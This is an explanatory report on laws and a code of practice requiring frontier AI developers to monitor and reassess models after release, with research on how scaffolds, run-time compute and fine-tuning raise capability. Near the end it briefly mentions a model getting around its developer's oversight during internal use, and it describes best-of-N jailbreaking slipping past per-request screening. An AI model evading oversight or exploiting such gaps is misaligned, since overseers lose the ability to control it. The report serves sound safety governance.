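# Duties to monitor and reassess frontier AI models after release

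## The laws, the code and the model that changes after release

Post-release duties for frontier AI models require the developer of a very capable general-purpose model to keep managing its risks after the public starts using it. The European Union began applying these duties in August 2025 through its AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that fills in the detail. California followed in January 2026 with SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act start in January 2027.

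In a hypothetical case, a company tests before release whether its new model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. The model finds a way in but loses track of what it has already tried and gets no further. The company records the result, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. Five months later, a programmer with no connection to the company posts free agent software online that lets the model keep notes, run commands, hand parts of the job to copies of itself and start again after a failure. With this software, the same model gets through the whole network. The company's assessment is now wrong, although nobody has altered the model. The rules have to settle who, if anyone, must reassess it.

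The company that trained the model has the test results and the staff, but it may never hear about the programmer's software. The programmer knows the software but may never have run a safety evaluation, and a business that sells the model and the software together as a product may know neither well. All the laws here put their main duties on the company that trained the model, and it is much less clear whether those duties extend to what the programmer did.

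### Weights, scaffolds and computing power

A frontier AI model is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training. People use it to make a model better at a particular task or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

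A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with, without changing its weights. The programmer's agent software in the invented case is a scaffold. Run-time computing is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. More of it often improves the answers, since a user can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt.

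Any of these, or better prompting, can produce a post-release gain, meaning capability that a model shows after release but did not show when its developer assessed it. Such gains can be large enough to undermine a risk assessment. Some of that capability may not be new. Testers have to work to bring out what a model can do, which is called elicitation, and a test with little elicitation will miss capability the model already had at release. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether the programmer added a capability or found one that was already there.

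A developer's options for dealing with any of this depend on how it released the model. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can keep logs, block an account, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. The developer cannot take the model back or see what happens on other people's machines, so it would learn of the new agent software from public sources.

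European law also distinguishes between a model and an AI system. A chatbot or a coding agent is a system, and the model is a component inside it. The AI Act has separate rules for the two, which are easy to confuse because they share some terms.

### Four instruments and their dates

The AI Act is binding law throughout the EU. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU category for the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") sets out these duties in more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

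The most exact European rules on what to do after release are in the Code, which developers can decline to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance with the Act. A company that signs, called a Signatory, can point to its adherence to the Code, while any other company must still satisfy Articles 53 and 55 and show by some other means that it does.

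The duties applied to new models a year before the regulator could enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, could demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall only from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

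The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change these duties. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full list of amendments, which goes straight from Article 50 to Article 56, so the articles with the threshold and the duties of model providers are unchanged. The omnibus did postpone the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the monitoring that the Code expects of model developers, which is separate from the "post-market monitoring system" defined in the Act, despite the similar name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up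 copy of the Act, shows that the defined term concerns AI systems.

One amendment, to Article 56(6), affects the Code. Under the new text, the Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, assesses whether codes of practice cover Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the codes' adequacy. The old text also let the Commission give a code general validity across the Union, but the new text omits that power, which was one way to turn a voluntary code into a general rule.

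The three American laws are statutes and bind every company they cover. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating a follow-up amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the amended act borrows much of its language from California's law. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, so companies' duties in New York could grow without a new statute.

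Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the local public radio report *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WGLT, 2026). The last section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets an effective date of 1 January 2027. However, large developers don't need a published safety framework (their written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks) or a yearly outside audit until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, also puts the framework and audit in 2028, and puts the state disclosure statement and whistleblower rules in 2027.

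The remaining duties are to publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report incidents. The act sets no later date for either, so on a plain reading both begin in January 2027. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but Illinois does not require large developers to have a framework for the first year. Presumably most will use the one they already publish for California.

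| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models released from that day |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's model duties |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; the Illinois act, apart from frameworks and audits |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
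| 1 January 2028 | Frameworks and yearly audits in Illinois |

The two law firms disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because a developer that serves the whole country will fall under all of them. Wiley Rein, writing before Illinois had acted, called New York's law "another unique state standard", in tension with the federal government's wish for one national law. Davis Wright Tremaine's reading fits the definitions and thresholds better, since whole paragraphs match almost word for word. The deadlines give Wiley Rein's view some support, since California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report and the other two states allow 72 hours.

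### Which models and which companies

All four instruments identify the models they cover by the amount of computing used in training, measured in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. The Commission can change that threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The three states define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

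California's computing threshold covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. Illinois uses the same wording. Who counts as the developer of a model that somebody else has fine-tuned is a separate question. Neither law lists run-time computing or scaffolds (software built around a model). A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is over the European threshold but under the American one, and it stays there however capable somebody's agent software later makes it. Someone who only writes such software is not covered by the state laws either, because they define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

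The state laws divide frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations must still report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report. That report must include basic items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not a summary of risk assessments. Because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, a company can become large well after it releases a model.

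The EU category has no revenue test, and the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. California's lawmakers knew that the thresholds in SB 53 would leave some models out. They wrote in the bill's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

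They also expected other people to build on the covered models. Under the definitions in California and Illinois, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, copy or change it, or put it in "combination with other software". Those words fairly describe what the programmer did, but they are part of the definition of the developer's act of release, and a definition by itself doesn't oblige anyone to check what the combination can do.

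### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission's list of Signatories had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, though the Commission warns that new names can take time to appear. The companies are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

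xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has signed only one of the three chapters, on safety and security. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For post-release risk this makes little difference, because the safety and security chapter is where the Code deals with Article 55. The same chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so a signature from a company with no such model adds nothing on this subject.

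Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code. Their absence matters because all three have published the weights of major models, and developers of downloadable models are the least able to see what others do with them. Article 55 still binds the three companies for any model with systemic risk that they place on the Union market, but they have not committed to the Code's account of how to comply.

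### The four working parts

After release, the instruments together require monitoring, reassessment, documentation and incident reports. Each requirement would apply to the invented case at a different point.

Monitoring, which the Code calls post-market monitoring, means gathering information about a model from its release until its withdrawal. The company's monitoring determines whether it finds out about the agent software at all. The methods that the Future of Life Institute lists from the Code include user feedback, bug bounties and watching code repositories. A free scaffold would probably appear in a code repository.

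Reassessment means doing the risk assessment again, and the texts differ on what triggers it. Under the Code, one trigger is an actual or expected substantial change in how AI systems integrate the model. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its own framework when it will revisit that framework and when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

Documentation determines who else learns of the result. A Signatory updates a confidential Model Report for the AI Office, while the state laws rely mainly on the public transparency report. Incident reports are mostly required only after harm. The company might find the agent software, repeat its test and see the model take over the whole network, and still have no incident to report because nobody has been hurt yet.

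## How much capability is added after release

The company in the hypothetical case recorded its test result honestly, but its assessment was still wrong because someone else found a better way to use the same weights. Researchers have measured this effect on real models many times. The gains come from scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning, more computing at run time, and better prompting, though people usually combine these. For example, a new scaffold includes its own prompts and often lets the model work for longer. Some of the measured gains are very large, while others disappear when someone repeats the test on different tasks.

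### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point rise can mean very different things on a maths test and a coding test. To make gains comparable, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into the increase in training computing that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model is trained with an amount of computing C, and some technique lifts its score to q. If training a model to reach q without the technique would take an amount of computing D, the compute-equivalent gain is D/C. A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the computing would have.

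One example uses PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022. Google trained one version with 62 billion weights and another with 540 billion, both on 780 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the smaller model took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations and the larger one about 2.5 × 10^24. On a set of school maths problems, the smaller model beat the larger one when its prompt included a few examples worked out step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Matching that score by training alone would have taken at least as much computing as the larger model used, so the technique was equivalent to increasing the smaller model's training computing by a factor of at least roughly 9. It needed no extra training, but each answer took up to ten times as much computing to produce.

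The estimate of 9 is probably too high. Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size, which made it a weak baseline, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used had some incentive to pick tests that made their techniques look good.

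These figures are dated because they describe models from about 2020 to 2023, and developers have since built many of the techniques into training. Fine-tuning on human feedback, which had one of the largest gains in the survey, was already standard practice by 2023. Today's reasoning models work through problems step by step without being prompted to, so a developer's tests of these models already include the gain from step-by-step prompting.

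Changing only the wording of a prompt now has little effect on scores in simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings with the open-weight model gpt-oss on 198 difficult science questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. Prompts can still matter a lot for agents, but an agent's prompts are part of its scaffold and their effect is hard to measure separately.

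The unit also doesn't work for agents. An agent's task is often impossible for a model without tools, however large the model is, so there is no D to estimate. Most later researchers have instead tested the same model in different setups.

### Scaffolds and tools

In late November 2025, the team behind Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each of the 45 tasks gives the model the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the model has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers. The team checked and got 78% (*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*).

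The better scaffold was also cheaper, at $87 for the full run in Claude Code compared with $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Carlini had also pointed out grading errors. The score rose to 95% after the team checked and corrected them, but this last increase did not reflect any added capability.

The previous model, Opus 4.1, had instead scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%). The team is unsure why the order changed. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code, so it could have measured the higher score before release. If it did, it learned nothing new from Carlini's result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026)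 reports a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored about 44 points higher on CORE-Bench in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, than in CORE-Agent.

Switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's scores much less on other tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, the model scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

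*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found no gain from either scaffold over METR's baselines. It compares models by how long a task they can complete, measured in human working time. The baseline for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and for GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. One possible reason for the lack of gain is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, with a human checking the work, while the models did these tasks alone.

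*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with hypotheses registered in advance, on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general office work such as web research and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, another writes a complete plan before acting, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffold when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points.

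Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold. The comparison is imperfect because ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so the gaps may differ in ordinary use.

The effect of the scaffold on programming tasks may be shrinking. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks, Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) tested three newer open-weight models on 642 tasks, running each model in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained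 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 32% for the choice of task.

However, these models already solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to improve their results. The choice of scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

Some reported differences are too small to trust. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by the equivalent of 4 tasks out of 15, but chance alone could move a score by 2. Anthropic found that up to 6% of tasks in its runs of one agent benchmark failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model. Scores can also overstate how much useful work a model does. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers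 would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. A developer that tracked only that score could miss a dangerous task that the model had just become able to do.

### Computing at run time

Giving a released model more computing at run time can make it more capable without any new invention. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the security company Irregular let models work on hacking tasks for much longer than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, with software condensing the earlier history so that the model could keep going. The models solved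 about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the full limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, were 80% reliable on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. Given 50 million tokens, they were equally reliable on tasks that take a human about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its test at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure, much like the company in the hypothetical case.

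Outside hacking, the results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same simple scaffold. They compared scores at the budgets testers commonly use with scores at much larger ones, letting the models submit an answer many times.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
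|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The figures for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are low because testers already give models large budgets on these benchmarks, which captures most of the gain. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, the extra tokens barely improved results. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

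Feedback nearly doubled the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5 when the model was shown whether each answer was right. Most people with a hard question can't provide that feedback, but an attacker can see whether an exploit works. AISI also finds that more computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work. A fixed test budget is therefore a bigger problem for assessing cyberattack risk than for assessing, say, medical advice.

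### Fine-tuning

The gains from fine-tuning and run-time computing can add up. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. The version with 30 billion weights solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified on its own and 71.2% with a guided search over possible solutions. The same search added only 1.8 points to a version with 4 billion weights. If that pattern holds for larger models, testing the search on a small model will understate how much it can add to a large one.

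Commercial fine-tuning can be a much bigger undertaking. Cursor, which sells a code editor, describes how it made a programming model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and first continued the general training on data that emphasised code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning in an environment that closely copied Cursor's own product, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

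According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the final model's training computing came from the Kimi base. If so, Cursor used around three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had, far above the 1% typical in the 2023 survey.

Cursor then built its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on one index of coding agents and first on a set of hard programming tasks. Those rankings measure the fine-tuned model and Cursor's scaffold together, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning alone added.

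### When the gains appear, what they cost and who can see them

Some gains are available on the day of release, since any customer can pay for more tokens than the developer used in testing. Claude Code's advantage on CORE-Bench became known about a week after the first independent results. Other gains take months to appear in benchmark results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and the existing models that Epoch AI retested afterwards did significantly better. Gains from fine-tuning may have no obvious end date, because people can keep training downloaded weights for as long as they find it worthwhile.

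Almost anyone can afford a hacking attempt at about $10, and a public scaffold is free to download. Training on Cursor's scale takes a well-funded company, but the cheaper fine-tuning in the 2023 survey did not. AISI points out that capabilities once too expensive to use become affordable as tokens get cheaper. If a developer dismisses a risk at release because the attack would cost too much, the attack may be affordable a year later, even if nobody has written any new software.

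What the original developer can see depends mostly on who runs the model. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers of hosted models could analyse inputs and outputs through the programming interface and block risky enhancements. The developer also bills for tokens, so it should notice unusually heavy use, although it can't tell from a large bill whether the customer succeeded at anything. It can download and test a public scaffold. A private scaffold is harder to assess, because the developer sees the calls to its model but not necessarily the software that makes them.

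A developer that releases a model's weights may see none of the capability that others add later. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi, and the public learned of the connection when an outside developer spotted an internal identifier in Cursor's API, as Particle.news reports. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI, so Moonshot could have used that relationship to ask for test results. Someone who downloads the weights and trains them privately has no such relationship with the developer, and may never publish anything that reveals what the model can now do.

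## Watching a model once it is in use

A developer can't reassess its model for a new scaffold or fine-tuned copy it doesn't know about. Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter therefore sets out a duty to keep gathering information about a released model. The three state laws have no such general duty. They require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but leave most other monitoring to the developers' judgement.

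### What a Signatory has to find out

Measure 3.5 requires a Signatory to conduct "appropriate" monitoring to learn whether a risk from the model may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The Signatory must also use "best efforts", a weaker standard, to collect information to forecast when one of its models will reach the next level of risk. The full text of the measure is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

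The monitoring must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive users. Affordances are roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and the Code's list of them includes access to tools, other AI systems and computing power. The agent software in the hypothetical case gives the model tools and copies of itself, so the monitoring should cover that software even though an outsider wrote it. The "and/or" leaves some doubt about whether a Signatory has to look at all four for every risk.

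A Signatory that offers products built on its own model also has a binding duty to monitor the model in those products. OpenAI, for example, can't monitor only other companies' use of its models and leave out ChatGPT.

Signatories have much more freedom in choosing methods. Measure 3.5 lists eleven as examples, and Signatories only have to "take into account" the list. For example, a company has to consider watching code repositories, but it can decide against it if its other monitoring is appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The table below groups the eleven examples. Its last column follows from how each method works and is not in the Code.

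| Source of information | The Code's examples | Does it work for downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| People who contact the developer | User feedback, reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), talks with affected groups | Yes, if users know whom to contact |
| Other people's tests | Community evaluations and leaderboards, support for outside research | Yes |
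| Public places | Software repositories, known malware, forums, social media | Yes |
| Broken rules | Information about breaches of the model's use restrictions | Only if the breach becomes public or someone reports it |
| The developer's own records | Privacy-preserving logs, hidden reasoning that outsiders can't see | No |

A developer of open-weight models would find it hard to justify ignoring repositories and forums, because it has few other ways to learn how its models are being used. For a company that runs its models on its own servers for millions of users, the logs may matter more.

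The official version of the chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives Article 55(1) of the AI Act as the legal basis for this part. That provision doesn't list monitoring methods, so a company that hasn't signed the Code can ignore the eleven examples, but it still needs a way to tell whether its assessment is out of date.

Following the Code may not be enough to comply with the Act either. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that regulators will assume that a company adhering to the Code complies with the Act.

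The glossary ends the monitoring period when the model is retired "from being made available on the market". A hosted model is retired when the company stops offering it, after which nobody else can use it. With an open-weight model, the company can take down the download page while thousands of copies remain on other people's machines. On a literal reading, the company's monitoring duty ends at that point, even though people can keep improving the copies for years.

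### Smaller tests at trigger points

Measure 1.2 requires a Signatory to keep assessing a model's risks throughout the model's life, using monitoring results, information about serious incidents, and "lighter-touch" evaluations that the company runs itself. If any of this gives cause for concern, the company has to broaden or deepen its assessment or repeat the full process, and it must adjust its safeguards to what it finds. Measure 7.6 sets out when the full process is compulsory.

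The company must run the lighter-touch evaluations, which are smaller tests that can be automatic, at "appropriate trigger points". The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, run-time compute or affordances. For example, a company might retest its model every three months, and also before expanding access from a thousand testers to the general public, raising the limit on tokens per task, or connecting the model to a web browser. Each company chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in its safety framework.

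A trigger based on run-time computing could catch the kind of gain that AISI measured on hacking tasks. It would work best for changes the company makes itself, such as raising the limit in its own product. When an outside programmer publishes new agent software, a trigger based only on the company's decisions won't lead to a new test. A time-based trigger would, though possibly months later.

The new test might still miss the gain. Lighter-touch evaluations don't have to meet the standards in the Code's Appendix 3, which include the rules on elicitation. A company could therefore repeat its old automatic test in its old scaffold and get much the same result. For example, rerunning CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent would not have revealed how much better Claude Opus 4.5 did in Claude Code. To find such gains, the company would have to use its monitoring to pick the scaffold for the next test. The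 Code's structure makes that possible, but Measure 1.2 doesn't expressly require it.

Outsiders may not be able to check how good a company's trigger points are, because the company gives its full safety framework to the AI Office but publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit for reducing public scrutiny.

### Free access for outside evaluators

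To help with monitoring, Measure 3.5 also requires a Signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to its model. This access must cover the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, including its chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers), where these exist. The Code doesn't quantify "adequate" in either phrase.

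The evaluators must also get access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version trained to assist with requests but not to refuse dangerous ones. Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities from a tester. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. A tester who only had Fable might record a refusal on a hacking task that the underlying model can do. If somebody later finds a way around the safeguards, the result from the less guarded version will better indicate the risk.

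Companies can give evaluators access through a programming interface, on company premises, on hardware the company supplies or by publishing the weights. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and these criteria can be stricter for the versions with fewer safeguards. They don't have to provide access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model.

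The Code also protects the evaluators. A company may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train models on their test material without permission. It can't retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would materially increase systemic risk.

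This access is probably the Code's best chance of finding post-release gains before an attacker does. An evaluator can bring a new scaffold, allow the model far more tokens than the developer did, and publish the result. But the list of what evaluators must receive covers versions of the model and their reasoning, not permission to fine-tune. Evaluators who reach a model only through an ordinary programming interface may not be able to test what fine-tuning would add.

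### What the state laws ask for instead

California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, but monitoring released models is not one of them. The closest is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which concerns events such as a death or a loss of control rather than a rise in capability that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Another subject is reviewing risk assessments, but only as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

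The California Legislature seems to have expected much of this monitoring to come from incident reports. The law's opening findings describe incident reporting systems as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. The law also requires every frontier developer's transparency report to include a means of contacting the company, and it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A researcher who found that new agent software had made a model dangerous could write to the developer, but the law doesn't oblige the developer to investigate.

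A large developer can create a stronger duty for itself under SB 53, which requires it to comply with its own framework. If it promises there to search code repositories every month, that promise becomes enforceable, but a developer that promises little has less to comply with. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair reason not to prescribe monitoring methods, which date quickly, but a weaker reason to omit the duty to monitor, since the Code requires monitoring without fixing the method.

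New York and Illinois copy California's ten subjects almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois only require it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives the state more reason to object to a vague paragraph on identifying incidents, but it doesn't add released models to the list of subjects. In Illinois, yearly outside audits from 2028 will check whether developers comply with their frameworks, including any monitoring they have promised in them.

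All three laws require regular reports on models in use, but only on use inside the company. By default, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. Internal use could include having AI agents write the company's code or run its experiments, and one risk the laws mention is a model getting around the company's oversight. The laws set how often developers must send the summaries, but not how often they must carry out the assessments.

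The states differ on who can change the three-month schedule. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the change. The Illinois text also includes the words "agreed upon by the Agency", but they could refer to the written updates instead of the schedule. Illinois sets no later start date for these summaries, so they appear to begin in January 2027, a year before the framework duty.

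These summaries might occasionally reveal a gain in capability after release, because a company's engineers may well run a released model in better scaffolds, and for longer, than most customers do. But the company has to report only the risk from its own use, and can leave out what a customer could do with the same setup.

### What a developer can see on its own servers

A developer can observe a model most closely in its own products, because it writes the scaffold, chooses the tools, sets the limit on run-time computing and can usually keep the conversations. Anthropic already retained inputs and outputs for safety purposes in its consumer plans, including Claude Code, before it changed its rules for business customers in June 2026. But a business can also run Claude Code through its own account with Amazon or Google. Any retained data then stays in the cloud provider's environment, so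 a developer may depend on another company to observe its own product.

When customers build their own software on the model, the developer receives the text the software sends and the model's answers, and can often work out from these what tools the model has. Many business customers, however, have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals, for example, may need such terms to meet legal duties or keep promises to their own clients.

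OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems still screen each interaction automatically under zero-retention agreements, but only one at a time. This makes it difficult to notice patterns that span many requests. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, each of which may look like a single odd prompt, in the hope that one gets through.

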